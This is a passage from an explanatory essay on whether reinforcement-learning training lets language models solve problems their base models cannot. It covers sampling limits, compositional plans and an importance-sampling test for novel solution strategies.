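If none of 8,192 responses solves a problem, s, the chance that a single response solves it, is probably below 0.00037, but it could be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁴⁰. If one response does solve it, the base model can find a solution in a practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program choosing tokens uniformly at random would eventually write a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts.

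The sampling settings also limit which plans can appear. Yue, Wu and Chen and their colleagues all used a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95. Their tests therefore couldn't produce a plan that needs a token outside the nucleus, even if the base model would produce that plan once in 1,000 attempts at its original probabilities.

Training could also produce a plan that no training sample contained. Suppose a plan needs ten choices, each with a probability of 0.1 under the base model, so the whole plan has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Training on other problems might reward each choice separately and raise its probability to 0.9. The policy would then carry out the complete plan 35 percent of the time, and its total divergence from the base model would be about 18 nats. Wu and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a mechanism of this kind for some of ProRL's gains,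 in which training makes partly reliable skills work together more often.

In most comparisons so far, common training recipes made familiar solutions more reliable, but the trained models stopped solving more problems than they started solving. These results support a narrower claim than the one in dispute, because the experiments can't show whether a trained model reached an answer by a route that people would never take. The mathematics problems all had known answers, which the checking program needs, and the tests classified responses by their final answers.

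A more direct test would start from a successful plan that experts consider strange. Someone who hadn't seen the trained model's other responses could describe the plan's main idea, and a reader or a second model could sort new responses by whether they used it. If the trained model used the idea often, importance sampling could use its responses to estimate p(A), the probability that the base model would use the idea, even if the base model would need 10²⁰ attempts to do so once. Each response x would be weighted by p(x)/π(x), its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the trained model. These weights would vary widely for long responses, so a few samples could dominate the estimate. Working through the plan in stages could reduce this problem if the stages allow for other routes to the same idea.
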